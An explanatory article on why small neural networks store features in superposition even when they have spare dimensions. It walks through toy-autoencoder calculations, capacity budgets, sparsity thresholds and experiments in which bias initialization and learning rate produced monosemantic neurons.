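# Why small neural networks superpose features even when they have spare dimensions

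## Features, neurons and what counts as a spare dimension

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into long lists of numbers, one list for each of its layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work inside, want to know what those numbers represent. Many of the numbers in real networks are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated properties, rather than to a single one such as curved edges or French text. Since 2022 the leading explanation has been superposition, in which a layer stores several properties along overlapping directions. Superposition is usually said to happen because the network has more properties to store than it has room for. But small networks often make properties overlap even when they have room to keep them apart. How strange this is depends on what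 counts as room, which is not obvious.

### Features as directions, neurons as axes

A feature is a property of the input that a network can represent, though the term is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without committing to any. Its examples make the idea clearer. They include a detector for curves or floppy ears in a vision model, and a direction for gender in a word embedding, which is the list of numbers a language model uses for a word.

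A layer's list of m numbers is a point in a space with m dimensions, and m is the layer's width. In the picture that Elhage and colleagues work with, each feature i has a direction w_i in that space, and the layer's activation h is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value x_i of its feature:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_n w_n

Here n is the number of features. The sum doesn't require a direction to lie along an axis, so a feature may have one coordinate to itself or spread over all of them. The idea that features are directions is a hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists exceptions in language models, such as quantities that vary along curved surfaces. The hypothesis holds by construction in the small models below.

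Whether the axes mean anything depends on the layer. You can mix a word embedding's coordinates with any invertible matrix M and undo the mixing with M⁻¹ in the next set of weights. This gives the same model with different axes, so there is no reason to inspect them one by one. Other layers have what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis: something in the network or its training acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the axes special. Examples are an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the activations during training. Strictly speaking, only the coordinates of such a layer are neurons, although people use the word more loosely.

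### The toy autoencoder

Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, which makes it hard to say whether two of them share a direction. Elhage and colleagues therefore built a model for which the list is known. Its input x is a row of n numbers, and each number simply is a feature. Feature x_i is nonzero with probability p, in which case its value falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. When p is small the features are sparse. The model squeezes x into m numbers and then tries to reproduce it:

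h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, and column i is the feature direction w_i. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so the direction that writes a feature into h also reads it back out. The bias b holds one adjustable number per feature. Training adjusts W and b to lower the average of the loss

L = Σ I_i (x_i − y_i)²

where the importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i costs. In one early experiment n was 20, m was 5 and I_i was 0.7 to the power i, so that each feature mattered 70% as much as the one before it.

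Multiplying out the readout of a single feature shows what overlap does. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write it as

y_i = ReLU( ‖w_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) x_j + b_i )

The first term is the signal, scaled by the squared length of w_i. The sum is the interference, which is what other active features add to the readout of feature i. Its size depends on the inner products w_i · w_j, each computed by multiplying two directions coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. The inner product is zero when the two directions are at right angles; otherwise, they overlap.

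Suppose w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1 and their overlap is 0.6. An input that contains only feature 1, at full strength, gives a correct readout of 1 for feature 1 and a false readout of 0.6 for feature 2. A bias of −0.6 would reduce the false readout to 0, but it would also subtract 0.6 from every true reading of feature 2. Interference occurs only when another feature is active, so it happens less often when features are sparser. Without the final ReLU, the model never gains by representing more than m features. With the ReLU and sparse inputs, Elhage and colleagues found that trained models represented more than m features, along overlapping directions.

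### What a 45-degree rotation changes

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features and monosemantic if it responds to one. Polysemantic neurons are very common. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions a vision-model neuron that fires on both poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to use the language model GPT-4 to label the roughly 307,000 neurons of its predecessor GPT-2. Short explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of those neurons.

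It is tempting to read a polysemantic neuron as a sign that two features overlap, and the inference fails in a case small enough to check by hand. Give two features a neuron each, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), and then rotate both directions by 45 degrees:

w₁ = (0.71, 0.71)

w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71)

One neuron now carries 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂ and the other 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂, so both respond to both features. The inner product of the two directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and rotating back restores the original code. The toy autoencoder's output does not change, because it depends on W only through WᵀW, which a rotation does not change. Shi and colleagues use this example to explain why they define superposition by directions rather than neurons. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues had already drawn a rotated pair beside a pair that really overlaps, with polysemantic neurons in both, in *Polysemanticity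 and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022).

Overlap between unrelated features does always produce a polysemantic neuron, whichever axes one picks. If w_i · w_j is not zero, at least one coordinate must have a nonzero weight on both features, since otherwise every term of the inner product would vanish. But a polysemantic neuron may come from overlap, from a rotation, or from the task itself. In the forum post's example of the last case, a four-neuron network is trained to multiply two numbers x and y. A natural method is to approximate (x + y)² and (x − y)² and take the difference, so the neurons respond to both inputs, even though four neurons are more than enough to represent two quantities.

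A rotation is harmless only when the basis is not privileged. If the hidden layer also has a ReLU, the rotated code loses information. The inputs (0.6, 1.0) and (0.7, 0.9) both drive the first neuron below zero, which the ReLU sets to zero, and both leave the second at 1.13, so the rest of the network receives the same activations for both inputs. This favors aligning features with neurons in such layers, though in practice features often don't align.

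### Two definitions of superposition

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote, "Superposition simply means that there are more features than dimensions", or n > m. This is still the common usage. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, states the hypothesis as a claim that features far outnumber dimensions. Under this definition, "superposition with spare dimensions" is a contradiction, because a layer with a dimension for every feature has n ≤ m and therefore no superposition, whatever its weights look like.

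Prieto and colleagues define the term geometrically. A set of features is in superposition if two conditions hold:

- Interference: every feature in the set overlaps at least one other feature in the set.
- Recoverability: a single decoder, meaning any rule for computing the features from h, recovers each of them to within a chosen tolerance ε.

They measure recovery by R², which is 1 minus the decoder's mean squared error on a feature divided by that feature's variance. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and the condition requires at least 1 − ε. Without this condition, the definition would include features that the layer has merged. If w₁ and w₂ are identical, h contains only the sum x₁ + x₂, and in general no decoder can recover x₁ and x₂ separately. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) omits the condition and calls two features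 superposed whenever their inner product is nonzero, which seems too broad because it includes merged features.

Prieto and colleagues explicitly consider layers with fewer dimensions than features. But neither condition limits the number of features, and Shi and colleagues point out that a set no larger than m can satisfy both. The pair from earlier, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), is such a set, with an overlap of 0.6. The layer holds h₁ = x₁ + 0.6x₂ and h₂ = 0.8x₂, so dividing h₂ by 0.8 gives x₂, and subtracting 0.6x₂ from h₁ gives x₁, with no error. The two features are in superposition even though the layer has two dimensions. The question of why a network superposes features when it has dimensions to spare makes sense only if superposition is meant in this geometric sense.

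The geometric definition counts any nonzero inner product as superposition, however small. The weight vectors of a trained network are hardly ever at exact right angles, so experimenters need a cut-off. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), for instance, counts a feature as having a dedicated dimension once its feature capacity, the fraction of a dimension it has to itself, passes 0.9. How much superposition an experiment finds will depend a little on the cut-off.

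### Two kinds of spare room

A spare dimension is one that the network could use to separate overlapping features but does not. Experiments have given networks spare dimensions in two different ways.

One way to provide spare dimensions is to supply more neurons than features. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on data with 512 features, enough for two neurons per feature. However, a fixed random projection first compressed the 512 features into 64 numbers, so the features already overlapped before the network's own weights acted on them, and the hidden layer had to disentangle them. A polysemantic neuron in that layer therefore means that the network did not give each feature its own neuron, not that it mixed features that were separate in its input.

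The other kind of spare dimension is a direction left empty while features overlap elsewhere in the same layer. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a 2023 research report by Victor Lecomte and colleagues, studies a version of the toy autoencoder with at least as many neurons as features. Each input contains exactly one feature. Giving every feature its own neuron reproduces the input, but so do arrangements in which one neuron holds two features with opposite signs and another neuron holds none. Training can end in one of these shared arrangements because two features land on the same neuron by chance at the start. The network then mixes features that were separate in the input, even though it has an unused neuron.

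A layer can have a spare dimension even when every neuron is in use. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores two features in opposite directions along a diagonal, with w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, −0.71). Each feature uses both neurons, but neither uses the perpendicular diagonal, so a search for unused neurons would miss the spare dimension.

### The capacity expectation

If superposition comes from a shortage of dimensions, it should disappear when n is at most m, because each feature can then have its own dimension. We call this the capacity expectation. It complements what Lecomte and colleagues call the "classic origin story" of polysemanticity, in which neurons have to share because there are too many features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that when there are enough dimensions, the easiest solution is to place the important features in nearly orthogonal directions.

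In the toy autoencoder, if n ≤ m, we can choose n directions of length 1 at right angles to each other and set the bias to zero. Then WᵀW is the identity matrix and the output equals the input, so the loss is exactly zero at every level of sparsity and for any importances. If the features are independent, no arrangement with overlapping directions reaches zero loss. Independence means that some inputs have every feature active, and a perfect output on those inputs is positive in every component, so the ReLU has no effect. WᵀWx + b must therefore equal x over a whole region of inputs, which forces WᵀW to be the identity. This argument applies only when features sometimes occur together. In the data of Lecomte and colleagues they never do, which is why their shared neurons can also reproduce the input.

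Experiments also support the expectation. Prieto and colleagues trained toy autoencoders of different widths on 12 correlated features. At widths from 6 to 10, the models stored features in antipodal pairs, with two features pointing opposite ways along one dimension, but as the width reached 12, the directions became orthogonal. Researchers trust the expectation enough to use it to catch mistakes. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a model with 20 features and 20 dimensions should have given every feature a dedicated dimension. In the first run, however, about 8% of features were classed as superposed when each was absent from 95% of inputs, and about 82% when each was absent from 99%. The paper calls this result impossible and attributes it to stopping training too early.

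That diagnosis is fair for the best possible weights, which are all the proof above covers. The capacity expectation, however, is about the weights that training reaches. At p = 0.01, two given independent features are active together on one input in ten thousand. The features in an antipodal pair interfere with each other's readout only on those inputs, so training includes very few examples that would push them apart.

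## 2022: when sharing a dimension lowers the loss

The capacity account depends on comparing the loss from leaving a feature out with the loss from making two features share a dimension. A layer with one dimension and two features is enough to work through the comparison.

### Two features in one dimension

Suppose each of two features is independently on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise. Errors on feature 1 have weight 1 in the loss, and errors on feature 2 have weight r, where r is at most 1. The layer must store both features in a single number, h.

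The network could keep feature 1 and drop feature 2, so that h = x₁. It then outputs feature 1 correctly but always outputs 0 for feature 2, which is wrong whenever feature 2 is on. The expected loss is rp.

Alternatively, it could store the features as an antipodal pair, h = x₁ − x₂, and read them out as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The readouts are correct when only one feature is on. Feature 1 alone gives h = 1 and readouts of 1 and 0, and feature 2 alone gives h = −1 and readouts of 0 and 1. The code fails only when both features are on, because h is then 0, as it is for an empty input, and both readouts are 0. This happens with probability p² and gives a loss of 1 + r, so the expected loss is (1 + r)p².

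Sharing is therefore cheaper when (1 + r)p² < rp, or

p < r / (1 + r)

For equally important features, the threshold is 1/2. If feature 2 is only a tenth as important as feature 1, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 0.09.

| Importance r | Probability p | Cost of keeping only feature 1 | Cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
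| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00011 |

Shi and colleagues, who work through the case r = 1, point out that a network can output a dropped feature's average instead of always outputting 0. This reduces the loss for a dropped feature from p to p(1 − p) and, if the shared code stays the same, moves the threshold from 1/2 to 1/3. The loss from dropping shrinks in proportion to p and the loss from sharing in proportion to p², so sharing gives a much lower loss when features are rare. This difference in scaling matters more than the exact threshold.

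In the toy autoencoder, a feature can take any value between 0 and 1, which further reduces the loss from sharing. When both features are active, the subtraction leaves each readout short by the smaller of the two values. The square of that shortfall averages 1/6, whereas a dropped feature adds an average of 1/3 to the loss when it is active. Without biases, the threshold doubles to 2r/(1 + r).

### Adding a second dimension

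If the layer has a second dimension, each feature can have its own, which brings the loss to zero for any p and r. The antipodal pair still has a loss of (1 + r)p². Sharing a dimension helped only because the network would otherwise have had to drop a feature, which is no longer necessary.

An antipodal pair in a network with room for both features must therefore result from the path training takes, or from something in the loss that this calculation leaves out. The table shows that separating such a pair lowers the loss very little. With r = 1 and p = 0.01, moving from one stored feature to an antipodal pair lowers the loss from 0.01 to 0.0002. Separating the pair removes only the remaining 0.0002, or 2% of the original loss.

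Training can still give every feature its own dimension. In the final runs of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, models with 20 features and 20 dimensions did this at all seven levels of sparsity, with a loss near zero.

### Dropped, dedicated or shared

Elhage and colleagues mapped what trained models do when they have one more feature than dimensions. Their simplest map is for two features and one dimension. They varied the importance of feature 2 from a tenth to ten times that of feature 1, and the activation probability from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

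The map shows three outcomes: the model drops feature 2, drops feature 1 and gives the dimension to feature 2, or stores both as an antipodal pair. The on/off calculation roughly predicts where each occurs. Keeping only feature 2 gives a loss of p, so sharing has a lower loss when p is below 1/(1 + r). Under both conditions, the range of p that favors sharing is widest when the features are equally important and narrows as either becomes much more important than the other.

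The boundaries between the regions are mostly sharp, and Elhage and colleagues compare this to a phase change such as freezing. The boundaries are sharp because each arrangement has its own loss curve, and where two curves cross, the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other.

Three features in two dimensions allow more combinations. The extra feature can share a dimension with one of the others, or the other two can share one and leave the second dimension to the extra feature. A single layer can therefore contain both shared and dedicated dimensions. When features were dense (always active), the model with 20 features and 5 dimensions behaved as one would expect of a linear model, giving a dimension each to the five most important features and none to the rest. As the features became sparser, the model began to store extra ones in antipodal pairs. The less important features shared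 first, and the most important kept their own dimensions until the features were very sparse.

The same shift occurs in neurons. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which gives it a privileged basis, and trained models with 10 features and 5 neurons. When features were active on at least half of inputs, each neuron represented one feature. When they were active on about 20% to 50% of inputs, the three most important features each had their own neuron, and the other two neurons together encoded three more. Below about 8%, every neuron was polysemantic. But these results are the best of 1,000 training runs at each setting, so they show which solutions have the lowest loss more than what a typical run produces.

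*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found that the point at which features shifted to sharing dimensions depended on the number of features per dimension. With 40 features in 20 dimensions, 74% of features shared a dimension once each feature was absent from 30% of inputs. With 80 or 160 features, the shift came when each was absent from about 60%.

Elhage and colleagues missed one outcome. In a comment included in the web version of their paper, Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, exactly solves the case of two features and one dimension for a model without biases. When both features are common and important, the best weights can be nearly equal, at about w₁ = w₂ = 0.71. McGrath calls this the "confused feature" regime, since both readouts are then the average of x₁ and x₂. If both features are always active and equally important, the loss is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for either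 an antipodal pair or a single stored feature.

The confused regime merges the two features, so it is not superposition in the geometric sense. This regime may also depend on leaving out the bias. A model with biases could keep feature 1 and always output 1/2 for feature 2, which gives the same loss of 1/12 when both features are always active.

McGrath's other observation, which matters more for networks with spare dimensions, is that some of the loss surfaces have two minima, and training can reach the better one from far fewer starting points than the worse one. So even in this tiny model, knowing the best weights is not enough to predict where training will end up.

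### Why the shapes are triangles and pentagons

An antipodal pair is the simplest way to share, and it works because of the ReLU. For a linear version of the toy autoencoder, Elhage and colleagues give the loss as roughly

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_i · w_j)²

The sum on the left is smallest when every feature has a direction of length 1. The sum on the right grows with any overlap, positive or negative. With the ReLU back in place, if only feature i is active, with value 1, the loss from another feature j is I_j ReLU(w_i · w_j + b_j)². A negative overlap then adds no loss as long as the bias is not positive, and a slightly negative bias can also cancel a small positive overlap.

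When features are sparse, inputs with one active feature matter most. With five features and p = 0.01, about 98% of the inputs with any active features have exactly one. Sparse features are therefore well arranged when their directions point as far away from each other as possible.

For three features in two dimensions, the arrangement is a triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart and an inner product of −1/2 between each pair. If one feature is active with value t, the three readouts before the ReLU are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, so the output matches the input exactly. If two features are active with value 1, each reads 0.5, half its true value. If all three are equally active, the directions cancel and h is zero, the same as for an empty input.

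The way a model arranges five features in two dimensions depends on how sparse they are. In one series of models with features of unequal importance, the model trained on dense features stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the model stored four features as two antipodal pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbors in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their overlap is positive, about 0.31. The model counters this overlap with a negative bias, and makes the directions a little longer to compensate for the bias.

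Larger models contain many of these shapes at once. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and the features settled into antipodal pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and a few other figures. Each figure had its own subspace at right angles to the rest, so features in different subspaces didn't interfere. The arrangements resemble solutions to the Thomson problem in chemistry, which is to find how electrons confined to a sphere would spread out. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this neatness is peculiar to the toy model. Two of them, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, later added that the shapes tend to be cleaner when more features compete for space and when training runs longer.

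Some crowded layers don't form neat shapes. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found that when a model had 160 features in 20 dimensions, and each feature was absent from 99% of inputs, every feature overlapped slightly with very many others. The usual procedure for sorting features would have classified all 160 as dropped, although the model reconstructed them fairly well.

### Capacity as a budget

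Scherlis and colleagues turned the question of which features share into a problem about dividing up a limited resource. They define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where the sum includes j = i. If w_i is at right angles to every other direction, the only term left in the sum is ‖w_i‖⁴ and the capacity is 1. Any overlap makes it smaller. A feature in an antipodal pair has capacity 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, one in a triangle has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and one in a pentagon has 2/5. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "dimensionality".

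The capacities cannot add up to more than the rank of W, which is the number of independent directions among its columns and is at most m. The proof can be read geometrically. Each row of the matrix WᵀW is a vector with n entries, and C_i is the squared cosine of the angle between row i and the i-th coordinate axis. All the rows lie in a subspace whose dimension is the rank of W, so C_i can't exceed the squared length of the projection of the i-th axis's unit vector onto that subspace. Across all n axes, those squared lengths add up to exactly the dimension of the subspace.

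This makes capacity useful for detecting unused space in a layer. Two features stored as an antipodal pair in a two-dimensional layer have capacities that add up to 1, so one dimension is unused. For the overlapping pair (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), each capacity is 1/1.36, or about 0.74, and the total is 1.47. This pair uses both dimensions but still leaves about half a dimension of capacity unused. Crowded layers usually leave little unused. In a replication in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), the capacities added up to the number of dimensions when the model stored 16 or 17 features in 5 dimensions and when it stored 41 to 46 in 20.

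Scherlis and colleagues then ask how a network should divide its fixed capacity among features to minimize the loss. They assume that more capacity for a feature never increases the loss. The solution is to keep moving capacity to the feature with the highest marginal benefit, which is how much a little more capacity would lower the loss. At the best division, all the features that share dimensions have the same marginal benefit. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still above that common level when its capacity reaches 1, and it gets nothing if its marginal benefit is below that level even at 0.

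Whether any features share a dimension depends on how the marginal benefit of capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. If returns diminish, the network can lower its loss by spreading capacity across features. If returns increase, it should give a full dimension to some features and none to others, so no features share.

If the layer has at least as many dimensions as features, every feature can have a capacity of 1 without taking any from the others.

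Capacity may not be quite what a ReLU network is short of. The formula squares every overlap, so negative overlaps count as much as positive ones, although a ReLU makes the negative ones nearly harmless. This may partly explain why the capacities in the crowded model with 160 features, about 0.08 each, add up to only about 13 of the 20 dimensions.

### A threshold for sparsity

To get exact answers, Scherlis and colleagues switched to a simpler network. The target is a single number,

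y = Σ_i v_i x_i²

where v_i is the importance of feature i. The network has m neurons. Each takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the network adds up the squares and a bias. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best bias, the expected loss is

(k − 1) Σ_i (‖w_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²

The sum on the left measures how far the network's coefficient for each feature is from the correct one. The sum on the right comes from products such as x₁x₂, which are absent from the target but appear in the output whenever two directions overlap.

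The number k is the kurtosis, here the average of x_i⁴. It is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it, as sparse features are. If a feature is nonzero with probability p, and its nonzero values are uniformly distributed over a range centered on zero, then k is 1.8/p, or 180 when p = 0.01.

The critical value is k = 3, the kurtosis of a bell curve. At k = 3 the two sums have equal weight, and the loss is twice the squared distance between WᵀW and a diagonal matrix of the importances. With m neurons, this loss is lowest when the network reproduces the m largest importances exactly and ignores the rest. Below 3, the best solution also represents each feature fully or not at all. Above 3, wrong coefficients add more to the loss relative to spurious products, so the network does better by letting features overlap to cover more of them.

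Features then share if their importance lies in the range

2λ/(k − 1) < v_i < λ

where λ is a cut-off that makes the capacities add up to m. More important features get a dimension each, and less important ones get nothing. For the sparse features just described, sharing becomes possible below p = 0.6. At p = 0.5 the range is narrow, from 0.77λ to λ. At p = 0.01 it runs from about λ/90 to λ, so features of very different importance can share.

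A feature that is important enough can still get its own dimension, no matter how sparse the features are. Suppose there are six features and three neurons, and five of the features are equally important. The sixth gets its own dimension if it is at least 2.5 times as important as each of the others.

To test how much of this carries over to other networks, Scherlis and colleagues compared trained versions of their quadratic model and the toy autoencoder, with three different activation functions. Both showed all-or-nothing storage for dense features and a region of sharing for sparse ones, but the details differed. In the toy autoencoder, capacity often stays near 1/2 because features form antipodal pairs that don't overlap with other features. In the quadratic model, capacity changes smoothly and all the sharing features overlap in one large group. With six features in three dimensions,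 the toy autoencoder also made a feature share even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. This didn't happen with six features in five dimensions, where there was only one more feature than dimensions.

The threshold of 3 is specific to the quadratic model. It depends on squared activations, a single output and features that average zero, whereas features in the toy autoencoder are never negative. It also applies only to the best weights. With enough neurons, overlap does not lower the quadratic model's loss either, because the loss reaches zero only if every inner product between different features is zero, whatever the kurtosis.

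### Ten thousand features

The early experiments used at most a few hundred features. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy autoencoder on 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 were active on a typical input. They varied the width and counted how many features each model represented. They computed this count from the lengths of the feature directions, ignoring directions that had shrunk to almost nothing.

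In narrow models the features split into two groups, one with directions of length around 1 and the other with lengths close to 0, even though all 10,000 had the same statistics. Wider models represented more features, and beyond a critical width every feature had a direction of appreciable length.

The critical width comes from another comparison between dropping and storing. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width. Storing it adds interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the layer gets wider. If Ē is the average number of active features, the two balance at a width that grows as

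Ē log(n/Ē)

The formula is exact only in the limit of very large models, and its constant factor depends on how the feature values vary. For the values that Guo and colleagues used, the factor is 1, which gives a critical width of about 265. Their trained models were in the fully represented phase at widths of 350 and above, and a width of 350 means nearly 30 features per dimension. The formula also matches a classic result in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

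Guo and colleagues found that the model represented more features than it had dimensions at every width they tried. Even at widths where it dropped many features, the ones it kept shared dimensions.

They explain this with essentially the same calculation as in the two-feature case. Suppose a model stores m features at right angles and drops all the others. If it then stores one of the dropped features opposite a feature that already has a dimension, the gain is proportional to p and the added interference to p². With p = 0.005, as in their main experiment, the gain is about 200 times the added interference. A layout without sharing is therefore never the best one as long as there is a dropped feature left to add. When n ≤ m, no features are dropped, so the argument does not apply. All of the trained models in the study had fewer dimensions than features.

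### Common and rare features

Most of these experiments make all features equally frequent, which real features presumably are not. The two-feature calculation is easy to extend. If feature 1 is on with probability p₁ and feature 2 with probability p₂, dropping feature 2 costs rp₂ and sharing costs (1 + r)p₁p₂. The p₂ cancels, so sharing is better than dropping feature 2 when

p₁ < r / (1 + r)

This comparison depends on how often the feature that already has the dimension interferes with the less important feature, not on how rare the less important feature is.

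*Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models* (Jain, 2024) reports small experiments that fit this. Some of the most important features kept dedicated dimensions when they were also the most frequent, but when they were the rarest, every feature the model stored shared dimensions. Models also stored fewer features when frequencies were unequal. With five features and two dimensions, they never stored all five and often stored only three.

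Elhage and colleagues varied the frequency of one feature in a pentagon. The other directions moved away from it as it became more frequent and moved closer as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement switched to two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature no longer represented. Training often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements near this point, so the researchers had to fit each model several times and keep the best result.

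At a larger scale, Guo and colleagues also found that the rarest features are the last to get a direction. Unequal frequencies therefore raise the critical width, but they lower the loss because the model can give more space to the features that occur most often.

One of Jain's results suggests the opposite. With equal importances and unequal frequencies, the models dropped a few of the most frequent features and stored the rarer ones. Jain had no explanation for this. One reader suggested that a frequent feature interferes so often that the model does better using its space for several rare ones. Another suggested that the bias can account for a feature that is nearly always present. Both explanations require features that are active on a large share of inputs, whereas the features in Guo and colleagues' experiments were all rare. In one of their typical settings, even the most frequent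 feature was active on about one input in 200.

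## 2022: equal loss from very different neurons

The calculations so far identify the weights with the lowest loss, but they are less help when several arrangements are equally good. In late 2022, Jermyn and colleagues found such a case in networks with twice as many neurons as features. In some of these networks, nearly every feature had its own neuron. In others, many neurons responded to a large share of all the features, yet the loss was the same. This was the first clear sign that having enough neurons does not guarantee one feature per neuron.

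### Two neurons for every feature

Each of the 512 features was nonzero on one input in 64, so about eight were active at a time. The network saw them only through the fixed random projection to 64 numbers, z = Px. It then computed

h = ReLU(Az + b)

y = Ch

where h usually held 1,024 neurons. Here the bias b acts on the neurons, while in the toy autoencoder it acted on the output. Jermyn and colleagues trained networks on three tasks, all with squared error:

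- Decoder: recover the 512 feature values from z.
- Re-projector: output a different random compression of the same features, again into 64 numbers.
- Absolute value: given the compressed difference between two sets of feature values, output the size of each difference without its sign.

To measure how monosemantic a neuron was, the researchers switched on one feature at a time at full strength and recorded the neuron's response. The score is the largest response divided by the sum of all the positive responses. A neuron that responds equally to two features scores 1/2. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999. This threshold is strict, because a neuron that responds at 1 to one feature and at 0.01 to another scores only 0.99.

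The compression makes a high score hard to reach. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/8 of their squared length, positive or negative. A neuron whose weights match one feature therefore also receives a weak positive signal from about half of the other 511. With a bias of zero, it would respond to all of these signals and score about 0.04. A monosemantic neuron needs a bias negative enough to cut them off.

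### The same loss at every learning rate

One set of decoder runs varied only the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and five had two. The other four had neurons that scored above 0.9 but below the cut-off for monosemanticity. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most features, and Jermyn and colleagues could not work out how those networks computed their outputs.

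Overfitting can't explain the equal losses, because the researchers generated new data for every batch. The losses may not be exactly equal, since one caption in the paper describes the loss as slightly lower at higher learning rates. But any difference in loss was tiny compared with the difference in the neurons.

The pattern also held when a few features were common and most were rare. In those runs the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising after the loss had leveled off, probably because the network was still learning rare features that hardly affect the average loss. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the neurons have stopped changing.

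Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the different solutions lie in separate basins, regions of weights from which training leads to different minima. If a path of equally good weights connected the solutions, the networks would probably keep drifting along it after the loss stopped falling. They hold this view only weakly and did not search for such a path.

### Steering training with the bias

In the trained decoders, monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases and polysemantic neurons had positive ones. Jermyn and colleagues used this to produce monosemantic neurons by starting the biases near −1. Early in training, the signal reaching a neuron is only about √p in size, or 1/8 when p = 1/64, so a bias of −1 turns every neuron off.

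A ReLU that is off passes no gradient, so a network that starts with its ReLUs off would never learn. The researchers therefore applied weight decay, which shrinks a parameter a little at every step, to the biases alone. This moved the biases toward zero until some neurons began to fire, and ordinary training could then proceed. They turned the decay off for the second half of training so that the final weights would be a minimum of the original loss.

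With this start, the decoder became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, and its loss was as low as before or slightly lower. The starting value mattered little as long as it was below about −√p, but closer to zero, the number of monosemantic neurons dropped quickly. Since the loss function was the same with either start, the difference must come from the path training took.

Networks learn very rare features slowly, and biases that decay too fast have nearly vanished by the time the network begins to learn those features. Runs with this problem produced fewer monosemantic neurons, and slower decay restored many of them.

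It is less clear why a higher learning rate should have a similar effect. Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, found a possible mechanism in a simpler problem. Each input has d coordinates, one of them large, plus noise, and a small ReLU network has to classify the sign of the large coordinate. A negative bias helps by cutting off the noise. In a simplified model of early training, they proved that the bias stays very close to zero if the step size is below 8π/d² and becomes clearly negative above it. With d = 200, the threshold is about 0.0006.

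The gradient in this model pushes the bias down only while the sum of the output weights differs from zero. With small steps, the sum settles at zero and the bias stops moving. With large steps, the sum bounces from one side of zero to the other, and the bias keeps falling until the loss surface is flat enough for the bouncing to die out. Ahn and colleagues used plain gradient descent and a classification loss, whereas Jermyn and colleagues used squared error and a more elaborate optimizer. The exact threshold therefore won't carry over, but the mechanism might.

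### The 65 neurons that stayed polysemantic

Even the most monosemantic decoders had a small group of neurons that responded to very many features. There were 33 such neurons with 32 input numbers, 65 with 64, and 130 with 128.

In a decoder trained with p = 1/64, a typical monosemantic neuron stayed off until its feature reached a strength of about 0.4. Weaker signals were more likely to be interference than a real feature. Some features had two monosemantic neurons. The second was not redundant, because it improved the estimate by letting the output bend again at about 0.8 and follow strong signals more closely.

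An output of exactly zero is not the best guess for a weak signal, because the feature might be present. The 65 polysemantic neurons supply a small correction to every feature at once. Together they compute a nearly linear function, whose output is roughly the best copy of 512 features that can pass through 64 numbers. It should return about 64/512, or 0.125, of each feature's strength on average. Jermyn and colleagues measured slopes between 0.09 and 0.16.

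They could not explain why the group was always slightly larger than the number of inputs, but linear algebra suggests a reason. These neurons need positive biases to stay above the ReLU's cut-off, and the output layer has no bias, so the constant signal they produce has to cancel in the output. If 64 neurons carry a map of rank 64, their output weights are linearly independent, so cancellation only becomes possible with a 65th neuron.

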